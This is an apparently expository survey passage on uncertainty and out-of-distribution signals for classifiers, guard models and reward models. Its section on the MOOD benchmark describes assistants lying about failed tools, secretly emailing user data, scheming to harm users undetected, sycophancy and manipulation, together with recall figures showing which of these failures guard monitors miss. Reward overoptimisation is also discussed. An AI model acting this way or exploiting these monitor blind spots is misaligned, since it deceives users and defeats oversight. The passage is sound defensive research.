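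Rabanser and Papernot tested selectors under covariate shift, using corrupted CIFAR-10 images and a cancer detection dataset with test images from a different hospital system. Under stronger shifts, the gap to the ideal curve widened, and confidence scores became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the wider gap, because the ideal curve also falls with the classifier's accuracy.

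### When abstaining stops helping

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a worse version of this problem with satellite and aerial images. They took 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into features, and trained a linear classifier on the features for each of four datasets, leaving the encoders unchanged. They then added synthetic clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

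On clean images, abstaining on the 10% of inputs with the lowest confidence raised accuracy. As the images became more corrupted, this gain shrank to zero, and for a few encoders it became slightly negative. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that low confidence was no longer a reliable reason to abstain.

Some of the decline is simple arithmetic. If a classifier is right 15% of the time, even a perfect selector that abstains on 10% of inputs can raise its accuracy only to $0.15/0.9$, or 16.7%. The table shows this limit and the measured excess AURC. The last column divides the measured excess by the excess for a random ranking of a large test set, which is $-A\ln A$ for accuracy $A$. This ratio is a rough estimate because it uses the average accuracy of all the encoders.

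| Clouds | Accuracy | Largest possible gain from abstaining on 10% | Excess AURC | Excess relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.038 | 0.26 |
| Severity 3 | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.187 | 0.51 |
| Severity 5 | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.201 | 0.71 |

So the ranking got much worse, but by this estimate it was still better than random even under the heaviest clouds. Rejecting a fixed 10% of inputs was also far too little. At severity 3, two thirds of the answers were wrong, so even a perfect selector would have to reject two thirds of the inputs to avoid all errors.

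An operator who uses a fixed confidence threshold instead of a quota would abstain more often if confidence fell along with accuracy. In these tests, confidence fell too little, and almost every classifier became more overconfident as the corruption increased. Averaged over the corruptions and 15 of the encoders, about 10% of test images were misclassified with confidence above 0.9 even though their features had moved by more than the median amount.

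Temperature scaling couldn't correct this because Lehmann and colleagues chose the temperature on 400 clean images, as an operator would have to before the shift occurred. At cloud severity 3, encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles of five linear classifiers helped somewhat at that severity, but their members all used the same features. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty about the function it learns, roughly halved the ECE under heavy clouds but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

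The heaviest clouds covered the whole image, so some of these images may not have shown enough for anyone to recover the label. Abstaining on those images would be correct, and an ideal classifier's confidence would drop close to chance. The classifiers' overconfidence is still a fault, but it doesn't show that they would have been equally overconfident on a natural shift that leaves the subject visible.

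### Should a selector use distance as well?

Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing abstention on the features instead of the confidence, since the features did change under corruption. The joint rule partly supports this, because a distance in feature space might help estimate $r$. But the distance may also add noise to the ranking of familiar inputs.

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) measured this drawback on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, using a ResNet-18 classifier with 92.9% accuracy. The distance was between an input's features and the average features of its predicted class. A logistic regression, fitted to predict errors, combined this distance with MSP and entropy. The AUROC in the table is for telling wrong answers from right ones.

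| Score | AUROC for errors | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted answers | Coverage with risk certified below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 8 | 84.8% |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 62.0% |
| MSP, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 34 | 80.6% |

Adding distance made the ranking worse, especially among the most trusted answers. This fits the joint rule, because all the test images were ID, so $r$ was zero throughout and a signal meant to estimate it could add no useful information. *ShiftGuard* includes no shifted images, so the result doesn't show whether distance would help under shift. The result also comes from a single training run and a simple distance that ignores correlations between features.

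The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features, was also worse than MSP in Heng and Soh's tests, even though the tests included shifted inputs. Distance did better when they compared how close an input was to inputs the model had earlier answered correctly and to those it had answered incorrectly. Closeness to earlier mistakes is more direct evidence that an answer is wrong than distance from the training data, which is a reason to suspect a shift.

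Unlike OOD detection, selective prediction can offer a statistical guarantee on the error rate, shown in the last column of the table. Gogulapati tried each threshold on 1,000 labelled images not used in training. One threshold on entropy accepted 846 of them, including 15 errors, an error rate of 1.8%. The upper confidence bound on the true error rate was 4.0%, so this threshold met the 5% target. The bound is well above 1.8% because it has to hold for 315 candidate rules at once. On the 10,000 test images, the same threshold accepted 84.8% with an error rate of 2.05%.

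With only 250 labelled images, neither distance alone nor the three-signal score certified any threshold at 5%, while MSP and entropy each certified about 71% coverage. A score that ranks errors badly lets more of them into the accepted set, and a small sample widens the bound.

The guarantee holds only if later inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled sample. If 5% of later inputs were OOD and the classifier were confident and wrong on all of them, the risk with the entropy threshold would rise from about 2% to 7.8%, well above the certified limit.

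## Do these signals catch unforeseen failures of language models?

Many operators run a guard model beside a language model to flag harmful conversations. Like any classifier, a guard can be confident and wrong about inputs unlike its training data. Suppose that in every training conversation where an assistant uses a software tool, the tool works and the conversation is safe. In use, a tool fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. Because the guard has learned to associate tool use with the label "safe", it may confidently label the lie safe. Checking for low confidence would then miss the failure, just as it missed dogs with the automobile-truck classifier.

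Feng and colleagues use a case like this to argue for adding an OOD detector, which flags conversations that differ from the training data. In May 2026 they published Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), a benchmark that measures how many new failures a guard catches with and without such a detector.

### Failures held back from training

Published guards are hard to test on unforeseen failures because their developers have already trained them on huge collections of known failures. If someone found a new kind of failure, developers would probably add it to the next guard's training data, and the test would soon be out of date.

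Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own guards on 85,164 conversations that left out certain known failures. They took the prompts from an existing dataset, had a language model write responses with different degrees of harmful intent, and had another model judge how harmful each response was. The underlying language models' pre-training data may still have described the missing failures. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a guard learns what counts as unsafe mostly from its later training.

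The benchmark has seven kinds of held-out failure:

| Failure | What the assistant does | New part | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Answers a harmful request that the user has disguised, for example with a letter cipher | Prompt | 583 |
| Missing tools | Announces a new playlist after the tool returned an error, or pretends to have a tool | Prompt | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool calls | Checks whether 17 is prime, but first emails out the user's data without saying so | Prompt | 1,488 |
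| Insecure code | Completes a program in a way that lets attackers into its database | Prompt | 1,998 |
| Scheming | Plans in its notes to harm the user undetected, then gives friendly advice | Response | 1,006 |
| Extreme sycophancy | Showers the user with praise and confirms a mistaken belief | Response | 2,203 |
| Controlling | Nudges the user into harmful behaviour, such as lying to a shop | Response | 1,499 |

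Feng and colleagues checked whether these failures were absent from training by using a language model to search for them in a sample of the guard's training data. The model flagged matches in under 3% of conversations for six of the types and in 7.8% for controlling responses. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to the model's mistakes.

Recall here is the share of unsafe conversations that a method flags when its threshold is set to flag 1% of safe ID conversations. The test set has 2,160 safe conversations, so the threshold depends on the 22 or so with the highest scores, and a difference of one or two points of recall between methods means little.

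### Adding the scores

A guard outputs a logit, while a typical Mahalanobis distance in these experiments is between 50 and 100. Feng and colleagues combine the two with a weighted sum:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to novelty. They choose the largest value that does not reduce recall on unsafe ID conversations at the 1% threshold, which requires no OOD examples. But they make this choice on the ID test set, so the combined score's recall on that set is not an independent result.

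Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the threshold is 6. A conversation with a guard score of −3 and a distance of 60 gets a combined score of 3 and passes. A conversation with the same guard score and a distance of 95 gets 6.5 and is flagged. But if its guard score were −4, the total would be 5.5 and it would pass. A confident enough guard can therefore outweigh the OOD detector, even though the detector is meant to catch the guard's confident mistakes.

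### What the detectors caught

The table shows recall for guards based on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters:

| Test set | Guard | Five guards | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, ID | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
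| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven held-out types | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

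The published averages include the unsafe ID conversations, which are much easier to catch. On the held-out types alone, the guard's average recall is 31.3% and rises to 39.2% with both detectors added. Most of this gain comes from jailbreaks, scheming and sycophancy. The guard already caught most controlling responses, perhaps because they resemble the harmful advice in its training data.

The benefit also depends on the base model. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a guard with both detectors had a published average of 36.7%, slightly better than the 36.0% of a 32-billion-parameter guard with no detector. But with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, adding both detectors raised the average only from 40.4% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit that model.

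### Why five guards were no better than one

The ensemble's score is the highest of its five guards' scores. Taking the highest score helps only if at least one guard gives the new failures higher scores than it gives ordinary safe conversations. Feng and colleagues found that the five guards' outputs were highly correlated, so the ensemble behaved much like a single guard. Reward models fine-tuned from the same language model had a similar problem.

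The maximum is also a crude measure of disagreement. It is 3 when all five guards give a score of 3, and also when one gives 3 and the other four give −3. The variance between the scores would distinguish these cases, but the guards were so similar that it probably would not have helped much.

### Why perplexity misses short lies

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.5, the token's perplexity is 1/0.5, or 2. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict the safe training conversations and used its average perplexity over a whole conversation as the OOD score.

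Averaging perplexity over a conversation hides a short anomaly. Suppose a conversation has 500 tokens, and ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 2. A lie of 10 tokens with a perplexity of 10 raises the average only to 2.16, while 200 tokens of flattery with the same perplexity raise it to 5.2. This fits the results, in which perplexity helped detect sycophancy but not deception about tools. A lie may also use unsurprising words, such as "your playlist has been created" after a tool call.

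### Why some failures stayed near zero

Feng and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance from the guard's own features at the last token of the conversation. With features from the pre-trained model, before it was trained as a guard, the published average was 39.4%, only slightly better than the 38.8% for the guard alone.

But a guard's features mostly reflect what its training required. In a guard based on the largest Qwen2.5 model, the features of ID conversations lay mainly along one line, running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling responses lay along the same line, so the distance gave less information beyond the guard's own score. The tool and code failures lay further from the line and had the largest relative gains in recall, but the absolute gains were tiny. For example, recall for insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%.

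Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's features can fail to distinguish cases whose differences didn't matter in training. In the guard's training data, the label never depended on whether an assistant's claim matched a tool's error message, so training did little to make the guard compute a feature for it. Similarly, the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had learned no features that separated dogs from cats.

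### Harmless but unfamiliar

The 1% false alarm rate applies only to safe conversations like those in training. To test inputs that are unfamiliar but harmless, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance instead raised it to 98.4%.

At the same threshold, the guard with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations and 1.8% of conversations with insecure code. So a high distance showed that a conversation was unusual, but the change of language affected it far more than the security hole did. Perplexity seems to offer a better trade-off here, since it raised average recall on the held-out types by 5.0 points, compared with 6.8 for the Mahalanobis distance, with about a ninth of the false alarms on Swahili.

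The false alarms were easy to reduce once someone knew about them. After Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's data, it flagged only 7.6% of the Swahili test set, and the published average recall stayed at 44.8%.

Twenty examples among tens of thousands can do this because the covariance matrix is sensitive to outliers. Suppose the ordinary features have a variance of 0.01 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 10 units away in that direction. Their Mahalanobis distance is $10/\sqrt{0.01} = 100$. Adding 20 of them to 40,000 ordinary conversations raises the variance by about $(20/40{,}000)\times 10^2 = 0.05$, to 0.06, and the distance falls to about 41.

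The same change would also make harmful conversations in Swahili look less unusual, so detecting them would depend mostly on the guard. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so this drawback remains unmeasured. Swahili is also MOOD's only test of harmless but unfamiliar inputs, and users will bring many other unfamiliar languages, subjects and formats.

### Asking a model how certain it is

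Feng and colleagues also asked language models directly to judge conversations. They fine-tuned the models to follow instructions, without special safety training, and gave them written principles for good behaviour. In one prompt, they asked the model to score from 0 to 100 how well a conversation followed the principles. In another, they asked how certain the model was of its judgement.

With Gemma 2 9B, the stated uncertainty caught 7.1% of the held-out failures on average, and the score for following the principles caught 13.6%. The model sometimes gave very low scores to safe conversations, so the threshold had to be extreme to keep false alarms at 1%. For five of the six base models, the score for following the principles caught nothing in any test set, probably because more than 1% of safe conversations received the model's worst score, so flagging even that score would have raised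 too many false alarms.

Stated uncertainty was more useful as an addition to the guard. It raised average recall on the held-out types from 31.3% to 34.0% and flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. The score for following the principles also caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls, more than any other method in the comparison with this base model. A model that checks a conversation against written principles may flag an unexplained email even if the guard was never trained to treat such emails as relevant.

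### Would broader training work better?

Developers can also train a guard on more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding six of the seven failure types to the training data and measuring recall on the seventh. Averaged over the seven held-out types, recall with Gemma 2 9B was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both OOD detectors.

Much of this improvement comes from similarities between the failure types. For example, training on hidden tool calls alone raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. To separate the effect of similarity from that of diversity, Feng and colleagues also trained six guards on one extra type each and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. The single guard trained on all six types caught 81.6% of scheming cases, compared with 58.4% for the six separate guards. The separate guards caught more jailbreaks,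 68.6% against 61.2%, and both setups caught less than 2% of insecure code.

Feng and colleagues conclude that diverse training data help with some new failures but are not reliable enough alone. But the comparison probably understates the benefit of diversity, because the six guards together can raise up to six times as many false alarms as the single guard if each flags a different 1% of safe conversations.

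### Calibration of guard models

To get a probability from a guard that generates text, an operator applies the softmax to the logits of its two possible answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured this confidence for nine guards on 12 datasets. Most of the guards they examined closely gave the majority of their predictions a confidence above 90%. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for classifying prompts and 11.4% for classifying responses.

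Calibration varied widely with the model and the data. On one set of harmful requests, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 68.1% for the original Llama Guard and 8.8% for Llama Guard 3. When the guard model WildGuard judged responses to jailbreak attempts, its ECE was 9.2% for responses from the language model Qwen and 37.3% for those from Koala.

On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. Liu, Huang and colleagues treat the high ECE as a reason to doubt WildGuard's predictions. But an F1 of 92.8% implies an accuracy of at least 86.6%, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE. If both figures describe the same predictions, most of the ECE must come from underconfidence, which is less worrying in a guard that is usually right.

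They also tried to correct the guards' confidences. Temperature scaling lowered WildGuard's average ECE on prompts only from 14.4% to 14.0%. Contextual calibration measures a guard's bias by giving it an empty input, then corrects its other predictions for that bias. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe. The correction improved most guards' calibration on prompts, but raised WildGuard's average ECE to 24.1%.

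Neither repair would improve recall in a test like MOOD. With two labels, temperature scaling doesn't change how the conversations rank. Contextual calibration doesn't either, because it adds the same constant to the gap between the logits for every conversation. A threshold set to flag 1% of safe conversations would therefore flag the same conversations as before.

More recent guards have the same weakness. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers it tested, but their confidence was less reliable than that of its own guard, LLaDA-Guard, which had an average ECE of 8.75%. It also measures how often each guard is wrong with confidence above 90%, which is more relevant to unforeseen failures than ECE because a confidence threshold cannot catch these errors.

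### Requests outside a service's scope

A narrower task is to reject requests that a service doesn't support, such as a medical question sent to a shop's assistant. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, built a gate for this from a language model's internal features. They train a linear classifier to separate supported requests from a sample of unsupported ones, using features from whichever layer separates them best. They then score $M$ further supported requests and set the threshold so that a chosen share $\varepsilon$ of them, usually 5%, scores above it. This technique is called conformal calibration, and it comes with a guarantee:

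$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{supported request}) \le \varepsilon + \frac{1}{M+1}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $M = 999$, the gate wrongly rejects at most 5.1% of supported requests on average, if they come from the same distribution as the calibration sample. The guarantee doesn't cover how many unsupported requests the gate catches.

The table compares the linear gate with a Mahalanobis distance computed from the same features. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the share of requests rejected at the calibrated threshold.

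| Supported requests | New requests | Linear gate | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Banking | 0.98 / 94% | 0.99 / 92% |
| Newsgroup posts | Pairs of sentences from another task | 0.75 / 40% | 0.84 / 0% |
| Some banking requests | Other, unsupported banking requests | 0.45 / 4% | 0.70 / 18% |
| Some banking requests | Paraphrases of supported requests | 0.60 / 13% | 1.00 / 100% |
| Film reviews | More film reviews | 0.50 / 6% | 0.50 / 5% |

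The paraphrases show the same problem as the Swahili test. The Mahalanobis distance rejected all of them, even though they were requests the service supports, but rejected only 18% of unsupported requests. The newsgroup result shows why AUROC alone can mislead. If every new request scores higher than 84% of the supported ones, the AUROC is 0.84, but a threshold that accepts 95% of supported requests rejects none of the new ones.

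In a separate comparison on Llama 2 7B, the linear gate reached an AUROC of 0.958 on banking requests, against 0.468 for MSP and 0.418 for energy. This comparison favours the gate because it learned from sample OOD requests, while the other scores used only supported ones. In the table, the gate's AUROC on banking requests is 0.45, which suggests that its success depends heavily on the particular test.

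Li, Wang and colleagues also test whether a whole stream of requests has changed. Their evidence score starts at 1. With their settings, each rejection multiplies it by about 6 and each acceptance by about 0.74. A score of 100 counts as evidence that the gate is rejecting more than the expected 5% of requests, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% no matter how long the operator watches.

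This can work even when the gate is inaccurate on single requests. If it rejects 18% of a stream, the logarithm of the score grows by about 0.07 per request on average, so the score reaches 100 after roughly 65 requests. With the Mahalanobis distance, 76% of the streams of unsupported banking requests passed this test. So an operator could learn that the traffic had changed without knowing which requests caused the change.

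### Writing the unfamiliar examples in advance

Developers can generate OOD data instead of collecting it. For text classifiers, *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* had Llama 3 70B write examples of a chosen kind of unfamiliar text, then trained a smaller model with an extra OOD label. The table shows FPR@95, the share of OOD inputs accepted. The last column is for a model trained on real examples of the OOD data.

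| Classifier | OOD inputs | MSP | Energy | Synthetic data | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Maths problems | 100% | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Toxic comments | Programming tasks | 100% | 80.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Toxic comments | Film reviews | 92.3% | 70.4% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Harmful responses | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 92.5% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Harmful responses | Discrimination and hate speech | 93.4% | 92.9% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

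The toxicity classifier's confidence completely failed to identify maths problems as out-of-distribution, probably because they are so clearly not toxic. This does little harm if the operator only wants to block toxic comments, since "not toxic" is the right answer. Missing unfamiliar inputs matters more for a reward model that does badly on them. The study's reward model chose the better response 98% of the time in chat but only 58% in reasoning tasks. An extra output trained on synthetic reasoning examples distinguished chat from reasoning inputs with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for one trained on real examples.

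Better OOD detection did not always reduce errors, though. One test of selective prediction used sexual content, drugs and weapons as the OOD data. When each method discarded a fifth of all inputs, the synthetic-data detector removed 44% of the OOD inputs and MSP removed 27%. The classifier's error rate was still slightly lower on the inputs that MSP kept, because MSP also discarded ID inputs on which the classifier was unsure.

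Synthetic examples can help a detector catch kinds of text that the examples don't include. A detector trained on synthetic maths problems and synthetic statements about minority groups also caught all the programming tasks at the 95% threshold. But maths and programming are both very different from online comments. If a developer knew enough to generate examples of something as specific as a false claim about a failed tool, they could instead train the guard to label those examples unsafe.

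## What should be done with a flagged input?

An operator can respond to a flag in several ways, and each response needs something different from the signal:

| Response | The signal should be high when | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | the model's answer is probably wrong | a right answer withheld |
| Ask a stronger judge or a person | the judge is more likely to be right than the model | an unnecessary check |
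| Lower the reward | the reward is too high | a good response discouraged |
| Drop the example from training | its label is probably wrong | useful data lost |
| Collect a label | the label would correct many similar mistakes | a label that teaches little |

Chow's rule sets the threshold for abstaining by comparing the harm of an error with the harm of an abstention. A signal that works for one way of handling a flagged input can be useless for another. For example, two equally good answers to a familiar prompt are a reason to abstain from choosing, but not to consult a stronger judge, because neither answer is better.

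### Most flags can be false alarms

Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 70 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, 565 in total. Only 12% of the flagged inputs are OOD, and the detector misses 30 OOD inputs.

If a person needs three minutes per flag, checking them all takes about 28 hours, or 24 minutes for each OOD input found. Dropping the flagged inputs from a training set would remove about seven ID examples for every OOD one. Acting on every flag is worthwhile only if the benefit of dealing with one OOD input outweighs the downside of seven false alarms. That may be true of a quick automatic check but not of a refusal.

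A false alarm can still be useful, because the model may be wrong on the flagged ID input. But false alarms can fall mainly on one group of users, as happened with the Swahili conversations.

The share of OOD inputs can also change. If reinforcement learning raises it from 1% to 20%, the same detector flags 1,800 inputs, of which 78% are OOD. Each flag is now much more likely to be correct, but the detector misses 600 OOD inputs instead of 30.

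### Consulting a stronger judge

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a fast reward model by default and send only its uncertain comparisons to a large language model that reasons before giving a verdict. The language model is too slow to judge every pair of responses during training, but it is often more accurate than the reward model, which is unreliable on unfamiliar responses.

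Their reward model reads a prompt and both responses together and outputs a single logit $g$ for the preference. This avoids the free offset of ordinary rewards. To get an uncertainty, they pass the model's features $h$ through fixed random cosines, $\phi(h) \propto \cos(Wh+b)$, and compute

$$u = \sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

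The sum runs over the training pairs, $p_i$ is the predicted preference probability for pair $i$, and $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are constants. The expression has the same form as the Laplace approximation. The cosines make two inputs count as less similar as their features get further apart, so a pair unlike all the training pairs keeps a high uncertainty. The final reward difference is $g/u$. For example, with $g = 3$ and $u = 1.5$, the difference is 2 and the confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.88.

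The router uses only $u$ to decide whether to call a judge. A small margin on a familiar pair doesn't trigger a call, because Xu, Lu and colleagues consider this uncertainty aleatoric and expect a judge to help little.

They trained the reward model from Llama 3.1 8B on 6,766 preference pairs and used DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. As a control, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder test in which the style of a response often points to the wrong answer.

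| Test | Pairs sent to the judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

On RewardBench, the reward model alone scored 87.3% and the judge alone scored 92.3%. Sending the most uncertain 24% of pairs to the judge closed 3.3 points of that 5-point gap. On RM-Bench, where the two scored 68.0% and 88.1%, sending 27% of pairs closed only 8.6 points of a 20-point gap. The reward model's mistakes on RM-Bench were evidently spread more widely, including over pairs with low uncertainty.

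The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so the same number of calls took more time when pairs were chosen by uncertainty than when they were chosen at random. On RewardBench, sending the judge 24.1% of pairs chosen by uncertainty took 540 seconds, about as long as sending 42.5% chosen at random. The advantage of choosing by uncertainty is 2.4 points at equal numbers of calls, but 1.5 points at equal running time.

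Sending only the most uncertain pairs to the judge can be more accurate than using the judge for every pair. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, the reward model scored 95.8% alone and the judge 95.5%, but the combination scored 98.3%. The two models must have made different mistakes, and the uncertainty helped to pick the better model for each pair.

Xu, Lu and colleagues also used the router in reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the language model wrote four responses, and training favoured each response according to its average reward difference from the other three. They converted each of the judge's verdicts into a large fixed difference, or into zero for a tie. When the router sent about 18% of comparisons to the judge, the trained model had a win rate of 29.8% on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended questions, compared with 28.5% with random routing and 28.1% with no routing.

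These gains are small and inconsistent. With about 6% of comparisons sent to the judge at random, the Arena-Hard result was 26.5%, worse than with no judge. Either the results vary by a point or two from run to run, or mixing the judge's fixed differences with the reward model's graded ones does some harm.

Routing improved accuracy, but in Gleave and Irving's active learning experiments, choosing comparisons by uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random. Routing is an easier use of uncertainty because the signal only has to identify comparisons that the reward model is likely to get wrong, and the judge then corrects each one directly. In active learning, the new label also has to improve the model's answers on other comparisons.

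### Dropping training examples

Developers also use a reward model's confidence to clean its training data. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a filter that removes every pair in which a base reward model gives the rejected response the higher reward, which is about 25% of the data.

Such a filter can't tell a wrong label from a mistake by the reward model. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, and the reward model independently picks the truly better response 80% of the time. The model then disagrees with the label on 26% of pairs:

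| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 72%, kept | 8%, dropped |
| Model wrong | 18%, dropped | 2%, kept |

Dropping the pairs where the reward model disagrees with the label cuts the share of wrong labels from 10% to 2.7%. But more than two thirds of the dropped pairs had the right label, and those are the pairs that could have corrected the model. A correctly labeled pair is especially likely to be dropped if its responses are unfamiliar, because the reward model is more likely to misjudge it.

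Relabelling flagged inputs loses less data than discarding them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes this approach for tens of millions of preference pairs. If the current best reward model gives the labelled preference a probability above 0.5, the pair stays as it is. Otherwise a language model judges it again, using human preferences on similar examples as a guide. The procedure still filters pairs, keeping one only if its original label agrees with a separate reward model trained on human-verified data, and with either the language-model judges or the current best reward model. The human-verified data provide a check independent of the model being trained.

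### Lowering the reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. Pessimism means lowering the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain, so that the language model gains less from such responses. With an ensemble, the usual rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation $s$ from the mean reward $\bar r$:

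$$r_{\text{pess}} = \bar r - \lambda s$$

This makes stronger demands than routing does. The uncertainty has to be on the same scale as the reward, and it has to be large when the reward is too high. Suppose three reward models score three responses to one prompt, and $\lambda$ is 1:

| Response | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 3.2, 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
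| B | 6, 1, 2 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 5.0, 5.1, 4.9 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 4.9 |

A system using only the model that gave B a reward of 6 would choose B. A and B have the same mean reward, but the penalty puts B far behind A. Pessimism is meant for cases like this, where two of the three models correctly gave B a low reward.

C has the highest penalized score, but it may not be the best response. Suppose C is a long, polished answer that doesn't address the question, and all three models score such answers 4 points too high. Its true quality is then 1, and A is better. C has both a higher mean and a smaller standard deviation than A, so raising $\lambda$ only widens C's lead, and no value of $\lambda$ makes A win.

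### Why optimisation finds shared errors

Shared errors can matter even if few responses have them, because optimisation selects for high rewards, and a response can get a high reward by being overrated.

Suppose the true quality of responses and the ensemble's shared error are independent, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward is their sum. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. A random response has an average error of zero, but error makes up half of the selected response's reward on average. The best of 10 responses has an average reward of about 2.2, of which 1.1 is error. For the best of 1,000, these figures are 4.6 and 2.3.

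True quality still improves in this example. But if very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, the winner's reward is mostly error, and a longer search may not improve true quality any further.

Penalizing disagreement between reward models removes many responses that only one or two of them overrate. The responses that still score highest are good, overrated because of an error the models share, or both. In reinforcement learning, each training step makes high-scoring kinds of response more common, so a kind of mistake that was rare at the start can end up in most of the language model's answers.

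### How far do ensembles help?

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the earliest systematic test of ensembles against this problem in language models, and its results were encouraging. It studied overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward starts to fall. To avoid the expense of human judgement, the researchers measured the true reward with a reward model of 7 billion parameters, called the gold model. They trained much smaller reward models on labels from the gold model, and in some experiments they reversed 25% of these labels to imitate human disagreement.

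They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They then compared the mean reward, the lowest of the five rewards, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. (The variance punishes large disagreements more heavily than the standard deviation does.)

In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles improved the final gold reward over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Both pessimistic rules prevented overoptimisation, but using the plain mean still led to it when the labels were noisy.

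In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the language model moves away from its starting behaviour. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough with a pessimistic ensemble, while a single reward model required 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the reward models disagreed during training with noisy labels. The variance between the reward models rose to roughly 2.5 times its starting value when the language model optimised the mean, but it rose by only about 20% with the variance penalty. So the penalty kept the language model away from responses on which the ensemble disagreed.

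Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They also tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion that ensemble members fine-tuned from one pre-trained model are too alike. They pre-trained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

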